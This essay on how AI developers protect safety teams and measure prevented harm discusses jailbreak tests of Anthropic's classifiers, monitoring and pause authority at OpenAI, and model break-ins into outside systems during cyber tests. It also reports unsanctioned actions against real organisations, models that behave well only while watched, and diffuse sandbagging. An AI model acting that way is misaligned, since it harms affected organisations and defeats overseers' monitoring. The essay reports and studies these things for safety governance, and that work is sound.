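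If OpenAI used 30% of its computing power to run models that it monitors, the monitoring would take another 6% of the total. Even if it used all its chips for monitored models and their monitors, monitoring would take 20 units out of every 120, or a sixth. Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine" is therefore too high. OpenAI says that the computing power needed for monitoring varies a lot between kinds of work, and it hasn't published the total.

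Monitoring is better protected than Superalignment was. Executives could refuse Superalignment's requests for chips without delaying anyone else's work. Under the new rules, OpenAI can't run its most capable models in these tests without also paying for the monitors. The monitoring budget also grows with the work instead of staying flat as the company grows.

But safety researchers can't use the computing power that goes to monitoring for their own questions, such as training an experimental model or finding out why a model cheats. OpenAI says it is also investing heavily in alignment research, but it has published no figure for that. The company could spend far more on monitoring and still leave its alignment researchers short of computing power.

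### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff became public in the same week that it cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the investigation of the July attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently.

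OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, but did not disclose them. It did not link the dismissals to the July attack or to anyone's communication with METR.

The three employees, however, told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

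In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed researchers denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns and said it had not abandoned its commitments. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust".

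Outsiders can't settle this, because the evidence is in OpenAI's files. Companies have to protect secrets, and safety staff have to follow the rules too. But staff can't easily learn what they may tell an auditor if the company won't say what their colleagues did wrong. Even a justified dismissal could make the remaining researchers more reluctant to share bad news with METR. Madsen and Desai had warned that organisations learn less when they stigmatise the people involved in a failure. These three had not caused the attack, and two had helped to explain it, so any chilling effect would discourage the work that lets a company learn.

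David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin quotes his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He recommended the methods of nuclear power plants, where several layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

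If Robinson is right about how OpenAI works, waiting for failures to restore a safety team's standing is a bad plan. A company that learns by trial and error will keep having failures. Each one may bring new safeguards, but usually against something that has already gone wrong. Learning this way was tolerable when a failure meant an offensive chatbot, but the worst failures of a more capable model could be impossible to repair.

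OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The cancelled launch supports this reply, since a company that relied purely on trial and error would have released the model to see what happened. But most of the improvements OpenAI listed repair weaknesses that the July attack exposed, and Robinson says this is how the company learns.

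### Who gained authority

After the attack, OpenAI's safety measures became much stronger, but it is less clear that its safety team did.

| Change | Who runs it or decides | What the safety team gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a run after a serious alert | Safety, security and research staff | A share of stop authority |
| Mandatory monitoring | Automated systems, under company rules | Better evidence and a protected budget for monitoring |
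| More secure test environments | Mainly security and research engineers | Early access for its research |
| Staff moved to safety, security and alignment | OpenAI's leadership | More colleagues, with no published number or end date |
| Slowing or cancelling a model | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | A clear case in which a safety test changed the outcome |

The right to pause a run after an alert is a gain for safety staff because it lets people close to the evidence act without first persuading an executive. But safety staff share this right with security and research staff, and it applies only to activity the monitoring system has flagged as serious. When OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the framework still let the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on releases.

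OpenAI reportedly split up the Preparedness team within weeks of the attack, and nothing in its August statements reversed July's decision to put safety under a research executive. If it had weakened its safety teams because a quiet period had made the danger seem small, the attack should have led it to restore them as separate groups with more power. Instead, it repaired the weak points and kept its safety specialists close to the people who build the models. This response fits the embedding explanation best, but it also fits commercial pressure fairly well, because the attack had become expensive and another one could have damaged the share listing.

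OpenAI also plans to rely less on people. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, and it wants to be able to shut down runs automatically when there is a severe problem. With automatic shutdowns, a safety team wouldn't have to persuade anyone to stop a run during an emergency. But someone still has to decide what counts as severe and how many false alarms are acceptable. A research manager who wants faster training could weaken the system by changing those settings, and few people outside the company would notice.

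### How long the gains may last

At NASA, five years passed between *Challenger* and the first planned budget cuts, and the Shuttle was grounded for more than half of that time. Shuttle management moved to headquarters and stayed there for about ten years. In the drug industry, Haunschild and colleagues were able to detect the extra caution fading within eight years of data. These are only rough guides, but in both cases the effect of a serious failure lasted for years and then weakened.

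An AI company could forget a failure sooner than NASA did. NASA launched the Shuttle only a few times a year, while OpenAI had released several models in 2026 alone and kept changing the leaders of its safety teams. The drug study lists new executives and reorganisations among the causes of forgetting, and OpenAI had both in the summer of the attack. But an AI company may also get more reminders. Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models soon after OpenAI did, and frequent failures across the industry could keep a company aware of the danger even if it has had no recent failures of its own.

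Written rules may also outlast concern, because OpenAI would have to decide to drop mandatory monitoring, while concern could fade without any decision. NASA's experience suggests how such a decision might come about. In 1991, the complaint was that the layers of inspections NASA had added after the accident had become bloated and expensive. At OpenAI, the obvious target would be the 20% overhead of monitoring. If the new safeguards work, serious alerts should become rare, and a manager looking for chips will be able to point out that the monitors hardly ever find anything.

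## Ways to measure what safety work prevented

When a manager points out that the monitors hardly ever find anything, a safety team needs evidence of what would have happened without the monitors. Y2K engineers could get such evidence by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers have no test that direct, but they have several partial substitutes. The most convincing is to attack the same model with a safeguard on and with it off.

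### Testing a model with and without its filter

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check a user's request and the model's reply, and block the reply if it seems to help with, for example, a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In the main automated test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), 86% of attempts to trick the unguarded model into giving forbidden information succeeded, compared with less than 5% for the guarded model. The team also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions, but nobody found one. That prototype refused far more ordinary requests than the later version, so the human tests and the figures on the safeguards' drawbacks describe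 different systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sharply reduces the compute needed for screening. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
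| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human testing | Over 3,000 hours, on the prototype | Over 1,700 hours |
| Attacks that drew fully detailed answers to every test question | None found | None found |

The 1% is a rough estimate. The new system uses a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate version, which used about 50% more than the older type. If the older type's overhead of 23.7% still applies, the new one adds about 0.9%. A manager looking for chips would gain very little by removing it.

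Even large trials can leave it uncertain which of two safeguards works better. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 requests to the older type of filter and two in 226,000 requests to the intermediate version, less than half the rate. At the old rate, though, testers would have found about four in 226,000 requests on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

The larger problem is getting from blocked attacks to prevented harm. The expected number of disasters that a filter prevents each year is roughly

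*N* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *h*

where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares that get through without and with the filter, and *h* is the chance that an attempt that gets through ends in a disaster. The 2025 test puts *p*₀ − *p*₁ at about 0.81 for the attacks it used. Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year. If *h* is one in a hundred, the filter prevents about four disasters every five years. If *h* is one in a million, it prevents one every 12,000 years. Nobody knows *h*, and the experiment that would measure it is unthinkable.

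There is some evidence that *N* is above zero. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

Companies often measure a product change by giving it to a random half of their users, but no responsible company would test a weapons filter by switching it off for the other half. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an accidental eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. No outside event alerted the company to the gap during that time. When Anthropic found it, the company revised upward its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A team has to keep attacking its filters to know whether they work, because a missing safeguard may not cause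 any visible incident.

### Counting near misses

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2 million confidential reports of mistakes and close calls in American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all submit reports.

The system grew out of an accident that some people had foreseen. According to NASA (2021), pilots had told their company about the hazard, but the company had no way to pass the information to other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed the system, told AOPA, an American pilots' association, that the airline had also reported the hazard to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

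The FAA's first reporting scheme, in 1975, received no reports in six months. The pilots' union argued that reports could not go to the FAA, presumably because it also punishes pilots, and proposed sending them to NASA instead. The FAA now pays for the system and waives penalties for people who report within ten days and have not broken the rules in the previous five years, among other conditions.

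NASA figures show that by September 2017 the system had taken in about 1,485,000 reports and issued some 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 234 reports. It costs little for what it does. Connell told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that about ten part-time experts read every report within three days. But they fully processed only 20% of the reports, and funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept rising.

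Aviation near-miss reports help identify particular hazards, such as a confusing instruction, but they are a poor measure of whether flying is getting safer, because a rise in reports could mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system. An AI safety team that reported its annual total of near misses to the board would have the same trouble explaining what the number meant.

AI developers have an advantage over aviation because their models leave written records of what they do. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth break-in, dating from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar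 or worse severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A failure of this kind had already happened by the spring of 2026, but nobody had looked for it, so Anthropic would have described the period as quiet. A good record may reflect successful prevention, a small danger, or a search that was too narrow.

Near misses should also be counted per opportunity to fail. Few of the 481 million transcripts in which four break-ins were found were such opportunities. Anthropic's first-stage scan sent only about 2% of them on for closer review, and the rest showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's Mythos 5 model with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected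 real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This rate can't be compared directly with the four in 481 million, because the two cover different models, tests and kinds of misbehaviour.

The break-ins caused limited harm, so they are near misses only compared with a catastrophe. Other lapses fit the term better. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that the company itself disclosed, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

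Collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the reports it publishes with new models. METR (2025) had also made recommendations about tracking incidents in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

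Transcripts record what models do, but they don't show why a researcher left a monitor off. A company can learn that only if staff admit their mistakes, and the FAA's experience suggests that they won't do so to anyone who can fire them. Given Dillon and Tinsley's results, reports of close calls should also describe how close the harm came to happening.

### Recording decisions that safety findings changed

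A third kind of evidence is a change in the company's behaviour rather than the model's. If a test result delays a release, the safety team has affected the company's decision, whether or not anyone can prove the release would have been harmful.

In 2026, OpenAI publicly slowed Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Cotra noted that Anthropic had also reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

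Outsiders learned of these decisions from scattered announcements. Two delays that OpenAI's board committee had requested became public only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. A company could instead publish a log of such decisions with each model's report. Each entry would give the original plan, what the safety team found, how the plan changed and how long any delay lasted. The log would also need to include objections that executives overruled, because readers can't tell from a list of successes how often executives act on the team's objections.

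Keeping such a log takes a few hours per release, but publishing it would tell rivals about unreleased models, and an overruled warning could become evidence in court. Companies will be tempted to leave out entries about either.

A company's motives are also hard to verify. Amodei listed decisions that had been costly to Anthropic and good for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model, but conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doubted that any was a scheme but thought other legitimate considerations had forced the decision in several cases. A delay that a company attributes to safety may be partly due to a shortage of chips. It would help if the safety team recorded its recommendation and its estimate of the probability of harm before anyone knew what the delay would cost.

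The log would also undercount the best work. If a specialist persuades the builders to change a training method in March, that prevents an argument about the release in September, and no planned decision changes. A team that works closely with the builders could therefore look weaker in its log than one that objects only at the end. A company can partly correct for this by recording changes to training plans as well as to releases. It can also keep testing a model it declined to release, in a secure setting, to see whether the original finding holds up.

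### Whether the safeguards deserve the credit

None of these methods shows why a company has avoided a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tried to explain this for misaligned models. It argued that the company's models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if a model went wrong. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

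In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

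The reason for a low risk matters as much as its size. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that tries to, and that nobody stops. With invented figures, two companies could face the same risk today:

| | Able | Tries, if able | Not stopped, if it tries | Risk now | Risk once the model is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Company 2 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

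Nobody could tell the two companies apart by their records, because both are clean. Company 1 has been relying on its models being weak, so its risk rises a hundredfold when it builds a stronger model. If METR is right, Anthropic in July 2026 was closer to Company 1.

The prevention paradox applies only if the team's work prevented harm. According to METR, the safety team's work was mostly not the reason misaligned models have caused no catastrophe. On that account, an executive who concluded that the danger had so far been small would have been right, but would be mistaken to expect the same from the next model. Misuse is different because classifiers demonstrably block attacks that would otherwise succeed.

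Limited capability is also an unreliable safeguard, because developers are working to make models more capable and evaluators are having trouble measuring what they can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, although it thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing and becoming harder to measure.

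Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the period before AI sped it up. The company judged that it had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The evidence in the previous report, from February, was even weaker. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The models had done too well on the standard tests for those tests to be informative, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

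Outside review has weaknesses of its own. The October review was fairly light, drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and gave the company a veto, which it did not use. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and has no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

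Reviewers also depend on the companies for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the need for good relations with these companies shaped the process and some of its judgments.

### Gamed figures and harms that nobody can count

The main objection to these measurements is that they may make safety work worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people who are judged on a measured task will neglect unmeasured ones. A safety team whose budget depends on blocked attacks will work on filters, which let it report an impressive percentage of attacks blocked, and put off research on failures that have never happened.

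Teams can also improve a figure without improving safety. They can test a filter on easy attacks, define near misses narrowly, or fill a log with trivial delays. A team that wants a bigger budget can instead make risks look worse than they are. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on such tests. If it only learned to do well on the tests, its score is misleading even when everyone on the team is honest.

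The objection is a good reason not to set a safety team's budget by formula, but a weaker reason to stop measuring. Without figures, executives judge the team by the absence of disasters, which is a worse measure than any of those above. Outsiders can make the measures harder to game by choosing which attacks and transcripts to examine, as the UK institute did with its own tests.

For the rarest harms, better measurement helps only a little. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, a company would need about 300 years without one, with its models unchanged throughout. It has to reason instead from the parts of the problem it can test. But nobody can measure in advance how many people would carry out a biological attack if a model helped them, or how well a society would contain the attack.

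A model that recognises a test may behave well only while researchers are watching. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations, along with the chance that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or that their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they grow. In these cases, the tests would miss the failure because it was hidden or sudden, which is also what would make it dangerous.

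The report also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. If the tasks were safety research, the company would get weaker safeguards and slower results, and it might never find an incident to count.

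## Which structures protect a safety team's mandate

A company can measure its safety work well and still cut the team that measures it. How easily depends on who sets the team's budget, who can remove its leader, who can stop a release, and who can repeal the rules. If one executive holds all four powers and is also responsible for the next launch, the team keeps its mandate only as long as that executive wants it to.

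The best test of a structure is a long quiet period, when cutting the safety team would be convenient. AI companies' arrangements are too new to have been through one, but the US Navy, NASA, banks and nuclear plants have decades of experience with theirs.

### Separate certification in the US Navy

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's account. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the vessel. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the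 engine room, that the reactor then shut down, and that ice blocked the pipes the crew needed to bring the submarine to the surface.

Less than two months later, the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only whether a submarine stays watertight and can recover from flooding, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. A submarine can operate without restrictions only after the Navy certifies it, which requires signed records of the design, materials, welds and tests. If the records are missing, the Navy won't certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", so a manager can't get a submarine certified by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

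Three separate offices take part. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and approves exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

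People usually defend SUBSAFE by citing its record. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 in the next 40 years, but it lost only one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

That comparison overstates the evidence for the programme. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, and one of those losses began with a battery explosion and another with a collision, which SUBSAFE doesn't address. *Thresher* was the only loss in 18 years of the kind SUBSAFE does address. At that rate, the Navy would have had about an 11% chance of going another 40 years without one even if SUBSAFE had achieved nothing. The bad joints are better evidence that the Navy had a serious problem to fix.

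SUBSAFE also weakened during its own quiet period. In 1984, 16 years after the loss of *Scorpion*, the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the next year it made the safety and quality office independent. Auditors found discrepancies, and some components covered by the programme had broken down. A senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and reported that people were starting to treat the standards as goals. This is close to what the prevention paradox predicts. The *Challenger* disaster in January 1986 made the review more urgent. But unlike NASA, the Navy discovered its complacency through audits, before it lost another submarine.

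The Navy now tries to keep the memory of *Thresher* alive through mandatory annual training, in which staff watch a video about the disaster and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. If Dillon and Tinsley are right that people respond to how dangerous something feels, the recording may do more good than a chart of failure rates.

A rule that protects a team's veto does not necessarily preserve the expertise that makes the veto useful, and the programme has had more trouble keeping its staff. The Navy's engineering command hired over 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 because so many others left. Sullivan, who was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, worried that further compulsory downsizing would leave too few people to oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

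### What NASA borrowed and then changed

NASA was already studying the Navy's SUBSAFE programme when it lost *Columbia*. NASA and the Navy began comparing their methods in August 2002, and the *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) listed the Navy's model for checking compliance among the practices for NASA to adopt. Forty Navy staff spent the week of 13 January 2003 at the Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA prepared the Shuttle, and *Columbia* launched from there on its last flight on 16 January.

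The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to control the Shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly, and the authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had set one up by early 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to specialists through formal warrants, as the Navy does.

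That version lasted about a year. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA gave technical authority to the directors of its space centres and their engineering departments. People who knew the hardware and had staff to analyse it now made the decisions, and their funding for this work stayed separate from the programmes'. But the centres depend on those programmes for much of their work, so they were less independent than the board had wanted.

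In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the Shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off its fuel tank. This was the same O'Connor who had resigned in 1996 over the move of Shuttle management to Houston. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision for the same reason, and *Discovery* returned safely.

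The safety staff's objection reached NASA's leadership and was recorded, which had not happened before *Columbia*. But the administrator, who was also responsible for finishing the space station, still had the authority to launch. NASA's administrator only had to listen to the safety staff, whereas the Navy's programme manager needs the agreement of the other two offices.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

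Banks provide something closer to a statistical test, because one crisis hit many of them at once. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, who tries to limit the losses that traders and lenders could cause. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured the strength of risk management at large American banks. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had a member with banking experience.

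Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Their shares also lost less on the worst 5% of trading days, which was the study's measure of tail risk. Most of the score reflects standing rather than formal mandate, so the result suggests pay and rank matter as well as job title.

Cautious banks may have chosen to hire powerful risk officers, in which case their caution explains both the higher scores and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank's risk with its score a year earlier, from 1995 to 2010, and again found that higher scores went with lower risk. This makes it more likely that powerful risk officers reduced risk, but the banks' caution could still explain both.

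Lehman Brothers shows what can happen when a bank's risk officer is easy to remove. Madelyn Antoncic, who held that role, had objected to some of the bank's growing risks, and in 2007 Lehman moved her to a job working with government regulators. The bank collapsed the following year.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, now says that a bank's board should approve the dismissal of its risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. AI companies could easily adopt a similar rule. OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads in less than three years, and under such a rule the company would have had to explain each change to its directors.

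American regulations require large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. Such rules can't guarantee that anyone does the job. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it failed in March 2023.

### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, is better protected than the company's internal safety teams. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee became part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the company that builds the models. OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Executives who wanted to abolish that power after a year without incidents would have to renegotiate an agreement with both states.

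OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is less independent than it appears. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not. OpenAI also hasn't shown that the committee has its own staff or budget, so the committee may depend on the company for the evidence it needs to challenge the company's decisions.

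Authority over releases also comes too late for dangers that arise during testing. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that executives had called for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. The committee's publicly known interventions all concerned releases, and nothing published shows that anyone asked it about those tests.

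Executives can also protect safety work voluntarily. In September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That removes one source of commercial pressure for now, but OpenAI can restart the listing at any time, and it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

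### Anthropic's trust and its responsible scaling officer

Anthropic gives outsiders a say over its board rather than over particular releases. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explained that the trust would gradually gain the power to elect most of the directors. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of the seven, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

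Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the directors. Employees hold a separate class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote.

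It has long been unclear who can change the trust's powers. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch warned in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can now overrule it if the employees agree. Needing agreement from both groups is an obstacle, though many employees own shares and would gain from a higher share price.

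The trust should matter more as the founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their financial reason to put growth first.

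This structure protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but the company still has to pay its bills. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The listing and an accompanying private sale raised about $117 billion, so Anthropic can pay for a while. Eventually it needs enough revenue to cover these commitments, and delaying a release would put that revenue at risk no matter who elects the board.

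The trust also has only indirect influence over the safety team. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide how many people and chips the safety team gets. In December 2026, the known trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government on security. One of the five seats was empty when the company filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

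Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the responsible scaling officer helps decide whether a model has adequate safeguards and takes part in the decision to release it. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he has more influence than most safety officials but is not independent of the people building the models.

Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, the same month the trust gained its present voting rights. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, but the episode shows that a trust with power over the board doesn't make a safety rule permanent.

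Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* also stresses that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. That legal status would help directors defend a large safety budget, though it doesn't require them to approve one.

### Peer inspections after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within the year, American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, watch operators work, review maintenance and give the plant a confidential rating.

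The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't shut down a reactor, but a poor INPO rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to carry property insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership for coverage and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A plant manager who wants to cut maintenance during a quiet period therefore has to consider the effect on premiums.

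An insurer that rewarded plants only for avoiding accidents could discourage them from reporting problems. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can have this effect. INPO's inspectors look directly at how a plant runs, so a manager can't earn a better rating simply by hiding incidents.

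Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of peer pressure, which helped to remove the utility's leaders only after the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years before the NRC found operators asleep on duty and ordered it to shut down in March 1987. INPO then sent the utility's directors a harsh assessment of its management, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

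INPO has survived for more than four decades because the power companies share an interest in keeping it. A serious accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI companies may have a similar interest, but they have no common insurer and no regulator with the NRC's power to shut a site. An insurer could also cover a hacked customer's losses more easily than a catastrophe that exceeded its total assets.

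### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that will ensure staff carry it out. They can still weaken the framework, but they must publish any material change and explain the reasons for it within 30 days.

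The law protects safety staff more directly than it protects their teams. If employees who work on catastrophic risk report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Directors often see little of a safety team's evidence, and they could see more of it through these reports.

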